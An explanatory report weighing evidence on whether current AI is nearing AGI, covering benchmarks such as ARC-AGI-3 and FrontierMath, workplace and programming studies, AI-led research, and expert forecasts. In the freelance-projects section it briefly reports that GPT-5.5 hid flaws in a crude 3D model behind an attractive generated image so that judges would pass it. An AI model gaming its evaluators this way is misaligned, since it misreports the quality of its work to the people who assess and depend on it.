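Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols as well as neural networks, called Astra's notes "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). The notes support his view that symbolic models of a situation are useful, but they are weaker evidence that engineers must build the symbols in, because Astra seems to have devised its notation itself. OpenAI has disclosed too little about the system to be sure. Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

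### What Chollet concluded at each stage

When Chollet introduced ARC in 2019, he wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to handle it. In June 2024, when GPT-4o scored about 5% on ARC, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because LLMs drew money and attention away from other ideas. Afifi-Sabet reprinted the remark in October 2026 without its date and added that no model had come close to success on ARC, which was no longer true.

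Chollet changed his assessment in December 2024, when o3 scored 76%, or 88% with 172 times as much computing power. He called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, though not AGI. He thought o3 was probably using a language model to guide a search through possible chains of reasoning, which made it more than the plain LLM he had called a dead end. In 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he now expected AGI in about five years instead of ten.

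His earlier claim therefore still partly holds. Plain LLMs stayed weak at ARC until developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The results support his claim that pretraining alone is insufficient, but they count against replacing the whole approach, because these additions were built on a pretrained LLM.

ARC Prize (2025) still held that AGI needed new ideas. Its September 2026 analysis, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Chollet's most precise criterion, from December 2024, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas. If many people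 find that hard too, as seems likely, a low score would not show by Chollet's criterion that AGI was still missing.

### FrontierMath and the length of tasks

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 was also meant to leave plenty of room for improvement. It consists of research-level mathematics problems that could take a specialist weeks, with answers a computer can check. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% in September 2026. The two scores come from slightly different sets, because Epoch corrected the problems in between and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

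METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures the length of tasks instead of a percentage. It pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

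METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 50% time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the recent horizons by up to 20%. In May, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for METR's 80% horizon.

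The method now has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take a person eight hours or more, so METR has little data for fitting a curve when a model completes most of them. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and it considers any figure above that unreliable. This series therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down later in 2026.

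Time horizons are also much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If Opus 4.5 were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, as in Ord's model, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. It must have failed at a fair number of short tasks while completing some very long ones, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for it. These estimates are rough, and the 50% horizon could plausibly be anywhere from under two hours to more than twenty.

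### A profile of ten abilities

A single score can hide a missing ability. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores models out of 10 on each of ten abilities. The 30-point rise in total score from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was spread very unevenly across them.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
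| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The total depends on the choice of equal weights. A system could score 90 while unable to remember anything new, which would make it useless for many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not count workarounds, such as using a very long context in place of memory. A critic could object that an employer cares only whether the work gets done.

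GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher on vision and reasoning. But Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is little evidence that newer models would improve on GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories, because the adapter keeps Astra's reasoning only for the length of a game and the model's weights don't change.

### Whether the tests fell because the models became more general

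Optimists can point to how quickly scores on these tests rose. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, until o3. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 went from under 5% to 90% in 16 months, and the best like-for-like score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 81% in about nine months. When that score was 7.8%, Alberto extended the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and projected saturation by the end of 2026. The projection was right for scores with the adapter and somewhat too early for scores without it.

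There are also signs of progress in robotics, an area far from puzzles. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version, and beat most systems built to control robots. Anthropic says the model was not explicitly trained on some such tasks.

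Sceptics answer that developers know the tests and train for them. In late 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids as plain numbers but referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

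Small specialised systems give another reason for doubt, because they can do well on ARC without being good at anything else. Cognizant trained a 75-million-parameter network only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of a published set of ARC-AGI-1, matching o3's score on the semi-private set, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a method without a neural network that solved 13% of the published ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

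Leaked answers are a separate problem from training on similar tasks, and the evidence on leaks is more reassuring. The Fields Model scored 91.25% without an internet connection on puzzles its makers had never seen, so it can't have looked up or memorised the answers. OpenAI, which paid for much of the FrontierMath benchmark, had access to 28 of its 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, and Epoch held back the other 20. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If it had memorised answers, it should have done better on the 28.

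Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified requires a model to repair a fault in a real program, and the repair has to pass a set of tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. Of 138 tasks that models often failed, at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch's 2026 update of FrontierMath also addressed errors in 42% of that benchmark's problems.

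Such errors can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Some of the failures that sceptics cite may be correct work that a faulty test rejected. But a model that passes a faulty test may have memorised the expected answer, so very high scores on a flawed benchmark are suspicious.

Models with high benchmark scores can still be unreliable. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but that users were complaining of failures the day after its launch. Such complaints can't show how common the failures are, so OpenAI's own figures are more informative. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, which means it got more than a third of the questions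 wrong at least once.

The models available when ARC-AGI-3 came out scored below 1%, and the high scores all came after its format was public. Some of the rise was surely real improvement, since the hidden games differ from the published ones, but nobody knows how much. If models from 2026 do well on ARC-AGI-4 as soon as it is released, the sceptics' explanation will be hard to maintain. If they start near zero again and improve only after developers have seen the format, that explanation will look considerably stronger.

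## AI systems at work in programming, mathematics and AI research

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark once they know what its tasks look like. Real work is harder to prepare for, because instructions are often incomplete and a customer or colleague decides whether the result is good enough. If high benchmark scores come from general ability, models should also do well at real work. Programming is the most favourable field for testing this, since programmers use AI heavily and a computer can test much of their code.

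### Experienced programmers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The table gives the results of both trials.

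| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI saved time. But METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people. Participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

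In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from using AI. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Both can be true if people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as making an elaborate but unnecessary chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

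The 2025 trial's slowdown therefore no longer applies to current AI tools, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust what people say about their own productivity.

### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, which its engineers then approved. Both figures come from the companies themselves, which sell AI programming tools.

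Outside estimates for other programmers are much lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests (code changes proposed for review) across 224 organisations with AI projects. The true share must be higher, since many programmers use AI without leaving a trace.

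AI can write most of a company's code without making the company much more productive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their pull requests within a year. By April 2026 they nearly had, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. For every 10 pull requests before, there were now almost 20, of which AI wrote about 18 and people wrote 2. Nearly half of AI's contribution therefore replaced work that people used to do.

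The doubling still seems mostly real. He and colleagues found that the new pull requests were larger than the old ones, and that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Engineers did not have to undo changes more often. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The increase was also concentrated in newer parts of the code and barely visible in the oldest. This fits METR's first trial, in which people knew their projects well and AI was little help. Much of what an engineer knows about an old program isn't written down, and a model with fixed weights can't learn it by working on the program for years.

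The company was an unusually good place for AI to succeed, with no limit on how much engineers could use it. He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound, not an industry average. Engineers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines the effects of AI from writing code through to releasing a finished program. It uses data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

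| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Programmers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one stage, in which AI's output $A$ and human effort $H$ matter equally, is

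$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $Y$ is the finished output and all three quantities start at 1. If AI's output doubles and human effort stays the same, finished output rises by 21%. If AI's output becomes infinite, finished output rises by only 26%, because people can't review and release the code any faster.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. New apps became more common in most of them, but judging by ratings and downloads, people did not spend more time on new apps overall. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or good ones take a while to find an audience. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains may be larger.

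An optimist can read these results as evidence of human bottlenecks rather than of a limit on AI. A sceptic can reply that a generally intelligent system would be able to do the reviewing and planning too. Both readings fit the data, because companies may keep people in charge of the later stages out of caution, even where AI could do them. If companies hand those stages to AI and releases still barely rise, the sceptic's reading will be more convincing.

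### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's version.

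When the index came out in October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder had reported 16.1%, but that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

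Some of the rise came from how the testers ran the models. In the newer tests, a second AI agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for improvement. The testers also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. However, any customer could give a model a critic and a larger budget, so the higher score is a fair measure of what the whole system can now achieve.

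In METR's programming tests, models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, how long a task takes people made little difference. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Success depended on the kind of work, as one would expect if models have many separate skills of very uneven quality.

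The models were also bad at judging such work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched people's. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. Asked to design a bathroom in 3D, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and hid its flaws by attaching an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. Unreliable AI judges are a problem for reinforcement learning, because developers may have to pay people to judge work such as architecture or animation.

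Even a high score on the index would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, whereas many jobs involve working out what needs doing. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work from their own organisation, Epoch, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background themselves, and the testers judged the results by the standard they expect of employees. In February, models had failed every task in a smaller test by one of Epoch's researchers. In the larger test in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements.

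A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model can therefore have the highest measured ability of any AI system and still fall short at an ordinary office job. This counts against the claim that current systems are already AGI, but not against continued progress, because scores on real projects are also rising quickly.

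### New results in mathematics and biology

A system that could only recombine existing knowledge might still do most office work. Research is a harder test because nobody has the answer beforehand. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects unsolved problems from working mathematicians. Nobody can leak the solution to an unsolved problem, so solving one is better evidence of reasoning than a high score on problems with known answers.

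But it can be hard to tell whether a problem is really unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, replied that "open" there only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers, which was useful but not new mathematics. A stronger case came in January 2026, when the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved one of Erdős's problems more or less on their own.

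OpenAI made a much larger claim in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The same model produced a result that OpenAI had claimed in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check is very reliable, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the one in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

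Specialists may need a long time to check the most important claims. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for settling whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth. It pays only after mathematicians have accepted a published solution for two years, so no solution from 2026 could win the prize before 2028.

In biology, the dispute is about how much credit Claude deserves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have supplied an important step. But if the group had already found the system and recognised that it was interesting, Claude did not do the part of the discovery that seems most difficult for AI. To settle the matter, Anthropic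 and the group would have to publish the full record of what Claude was given and how it responded.

As far as anyone has shown, these are all new results within existing concepts. A proof of an Erdős problem answers a question that Erdős could already state, and an enzyme system can be new to science without requiring a new idea of what an enzyme is. Even a complete solution of the Navier–Stokes problem would be a result of this kind, unless the proof introduced an idea that mathematicians went on to use elsewhere. Évariste Galois's work did this in the 19th century. He asked, in familiar terms, which equations have solutions that a formula can express, and his answer helped create the concept of a group. Mathematicians could check whether any of the 722 manuscripts similarly defines a new object that is useful for other problems.

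The results are evidence against the view that language models can only repeat their training data, but they don't refute the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones.

### AI systems doing AI research

Research on AI itself matters most to this debate because progress there could speed up further progress. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company calculated this figure itself, using ratings produced by its own models. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

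The share of work that AI leads is not the same as the increase in speed. If AI does a share $s$ of the work and takes no time at all, and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

For $s = 0.26$, the speedup is about 1.35. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed. The estimate is rough, because AI also helps with work that people lead, and people still spend time supervising Claude. But it fits Anthropic's finding that its research has not yet doubled in speed for a sustained period.

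Faster research also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies may need increasing automation just to keep up their current pace, if improvements are getting harder to find. They also note that most of the evidence comes from the companies, which have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution, and that outsiders can't see the internal records that would settle the matter.

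In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, including writing the code and running the experiments, but the original researchers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

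Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge another answer to their own question harshly. Still, the pattern matches the programming studies, in which AI was much better at producing code than at the other work needed to turn it into something people wanted. It also matches the results of a 2024 benchmark that Sarma and colleagues cite, in which AI agents beat human experts at research engineering when both had little time, but the humans made better use of additional time.

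### Whether current systems could find what they lack

AI research would not necessarily be at a dead end even if the insufficiency claim were true and the missing ingredient were, for example, a way to keep learning after training. Researchers would still have to find the ingredient, and current systems might help them find it sooner. Current systems might also be useful in this way if the replacement claim were true. Engineers used slide rules to design the first electronic computers, although nothing in a slide rule was of use inside the new machines. LLMs could likewise help researchers design a very different successor.

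Sarma and colleagues describe the opposing view, a stronger form of the insufficiency claim. On this view, current systems can neither become AGI nor invent the design that would get there, because inventing it requires creative leaps they can't reliably make. People would then have to make the breakthrough themselves rather than rely on automated research.

The answer depends partly on what is missing. Some advances come from trying many variations of a known idea and keeping what works. If the missing ingredient can be found this way, AI agents that can write code and run experiments could help a great deal, even if their judgement is no better than that of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. But if it requires a new way of thinking about learning, more experiments may not be enough. The mathematical results offer some hope that AI can do more than routine engineering, though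 mathematicians had already stated many of those problems exactly, and nobody has done that for the missing ingredient.

AI can be useful without making the conceptual leap itself. If researchers spend most of their time on engineering, agents that take over that work could let them test many more of their own ideas. How much this would help depends on whether something else soon becomes the bottleneck. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that hardware, data or theoretical insight will limit progress no matter how much of the research AI does. Computing power is a likely bottleneck, since some ideas can only be shown to work in large, expensive training runs, and writing code faster doesn't make those runs cheaper. The formula for software output shows how a bottleneck could limit the gains, although nobody knows whether AI research has the same elasticity of 0.25. Critics of the bottleneck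 view reply that very capable systems might find ways around such limits, for example by learning more from small experiments.

So far the evidence supports the modest version of the optimists' argument better than the ambitious one. AI systems already do a lot of the engineering in AI research, which probably helps people test ideas faster. But there is no public example of an AI system independently proposing a new learning method that gave leading models an ability they had lacked. One clear case, with records showing that the idea came from the system, would be strong evidence that current AI can help invent its successor. The lack of one is only weak evidence that it can't, because Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research as recently as February 2026.

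## Expert surveys, forecasts and the record of past predictions

Headlines saying that scientists consider current AI a dead end usually come from one survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a large scientific society, conducted it for a report on the future of AI research. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* is one of many articles based on this answer.

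### What the AAAI survey asked

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Academics have less financial reason than company researchers to be optimistic, but they see less of the unpublished work on the largest models.

Respondents chose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodiment. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, gives a figure of 36%. The 76% is therefore presumably a share of those who chose the AGI theme, although Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, presents it as a share of all 475 respondents. If between 31% and 55% answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

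The question measures support for the insufficiency claim, that the current approach needs some further ingredient to reach AGI. It reveals almost nothing about support for the plateau claim, because a respondent could expect models to improve enormously for another decade and still answer "very unlikely". Sarma and colleagues put "plateau and insufficiency" into a single camp in their review of AGI forecasts, which makes the two easy to confuse. The respondents did not endorse the replacement claim either. According to Live Science's article, they saw promise in combining reasoning models with other machine learning systems.

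The wording has also become less clear with time. In early 2025 "scaling up" mostly suggested more pretraining, but developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning and long reasoning. A respondent might have counted these methods as current approaches or as what current approaches lacked. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the report's contributors saw in the systems they had then, including long-term planning and continual learning. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but they still don't retain what they learn during use.

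Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols, would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes this as a heavy dose of an older kind of AI. But it isn't obvious how to measure such a share. If a language model writes a proof and a symbolic program checks it, people could disagree about whether the system is mostly neural or half symbolic.

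In the AAAI survey, 75% of respondents agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. This is a weaker claim than that AGI needs a body, and AAAI warns that the respondents were self-selected. Only 20% thought that research on embodied AI requires robots, while 52% thought robots were useful for it. The chapter on embodiment argues that acting in the world lets a system test its ideas about cause and effect, but adds that a body is not strictly necessary for this.

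An older survey gives some reason for caution about expert opinion on which methods will work. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a repost of a study in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned AI researchers and philosophers in 2012 and 2013. Respondents could pick any number of approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks (40%), large datasets (36%) and embodied systems (35%). Neither neural networks nor large datasets got a majority, though they were responsible for most of the progress of the following decade. The respondents could still be right about human-level AI, since it doesn't exist yet.

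### When forecasters expect AGI

Surveys on when AGI will arrive differ in whom they ask and what they count as AGI. AI Impacts, a research group in California, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group told respondents that the questionnaire would take about 15 minutes and asked for their best guesses. The median date by which machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was about 2060. In the 2023 survey, it was 2047. For a differently worded 2023 question, about when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. The 69-year gap between the answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast.

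The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more careful survey, from a panel the institute questions regularly. The panel consists of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about an AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

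Panellists were therefore predicting other panellists' judgement, so their answers are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of an earlier question of this kind after readers noticed an error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two long-running questions. One requires a "weakly general" system that can pass a Turing test and a few other tests, including playing an old video game. The other requires harder versions of such tests and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions.

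The AI Futures Project makes its own forecasts instead of surveying people. Its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. The project's main milestone is the "automated coder", which is reached when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
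|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Panel of experts, spring 2026 | The panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
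| About 1,800 Metaculus users, July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI system | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 | A general AI system, including the robot test | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An automated coder | Mid-2028 |

Different definitions explain some of the disagreement, since an automated coder could exist years before a system that outperforms lawyers and accountants as well as programmers. But they can't explain all of it, because the 2023 researchers' date for machines that do every task, including physical ones, is three years earlier than the 2026 experts' date for AI that does only office work. If both groups held the same beliefs about AI, the broader milestone would have the later date.

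### Kokotajlo's changing forecasts

In October 2026 several news sites reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date for AGI back to 2034. According to Voss, he made the change in January. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already responded to such articles at the end of that month in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which showed that their forecasts had shifted gradually. They also changed the default assumptions on their website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's.

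Kokotajlo has since shortened his forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in August that their forecasts had become slightly shorter again. The October reports therefore presented an old revision as news.

The August forecast is useful because its simplest version is easy to check. Let $U$ be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A value of 1 means no speedup, so the AI Futures Project assumes that $U - 1$ doubles at regular intervals of $d$ months. The time until an automated coder is then

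$$t = d \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{coder}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's estimates are $U_{\text{now}} = 2$, $U_{\text{coder}} = 20$ and $d = 5$, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. Based on METR's second trial, he considers 1.04 roughly a lower bound for the present speedup, $U_{\text{now}}$. Using 1.04 and keeping the other numbers unchanged gives 44 months, or about spring 2030.

Even a very low estimate of the present speedup delays the date by only two years. The growth rate matters more and is less certain. Kokotajlo based it partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who said their speedup had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them. The formula also assumes steady exponential growth, so its result can't be used as evidence against the claim that growth will plateau. Finally, the forecast assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically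 possible, so regulation or a voluntary pause would make the date later.

### Where well-known researchers stand

LeCun still calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to a September 2026 report in Alliancy, a French business magazine. That month, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, though he welcomed its use of symbolic notes. Karpathy said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. Hassabis thought in May 2026 that it could arrive within five years, though he doesn't think LLMs alone are enough. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI systems were starting to improve themselves across the industry, and called on companies to coordinate the pace of development.

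Some of these researchers have a stake in the answer. Amodei and Hassabis run organisations that sell access to large models, and LeCun's company is trying to build an alternative. Their past predictions are a better guide to their reliability than their motives are, but only where those predictions were specific enough to check.

### Past predictions that AI would fail

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) contains the best-known early argument that neural networks were a dead end. They proved that a perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights, cannot compute some simple functions if each of its units sees only part of the input. The smallest familiar example is a neuron that should be active when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If it is active when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$, it has to satisfy

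$$b \leq 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \leq 0$$

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Since $b$ is not positive, $w_1 + w_2 + b$ is also positive, which contradicts the last condition.

The theorems were correct. But Minsky and Papert also wrote that, in their intuitive judgement, extending perceptrons to several layers would be "sterile". They were wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train such networks to solve the problem above. So the insufficiency claim was true for the perceptron, since researchers had to add layers and a way to train them. But the replacement claim was false, because they kept the weighted sums and the idea of learning by adjusting weights.

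In a 1965 paper for RAND and a 1972 book, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised symbolic AI, which relies on hand-written rules. He argued that human intelligence depends on bodily skills and background common sense that nobody can fully write down as rules. He compared AI researchers to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He was largely right about hand-written rules. In the 1980s, companies built programs from thousands of rules supplied by experts, but the programs were expensive to maintain and failed on unusual cases.

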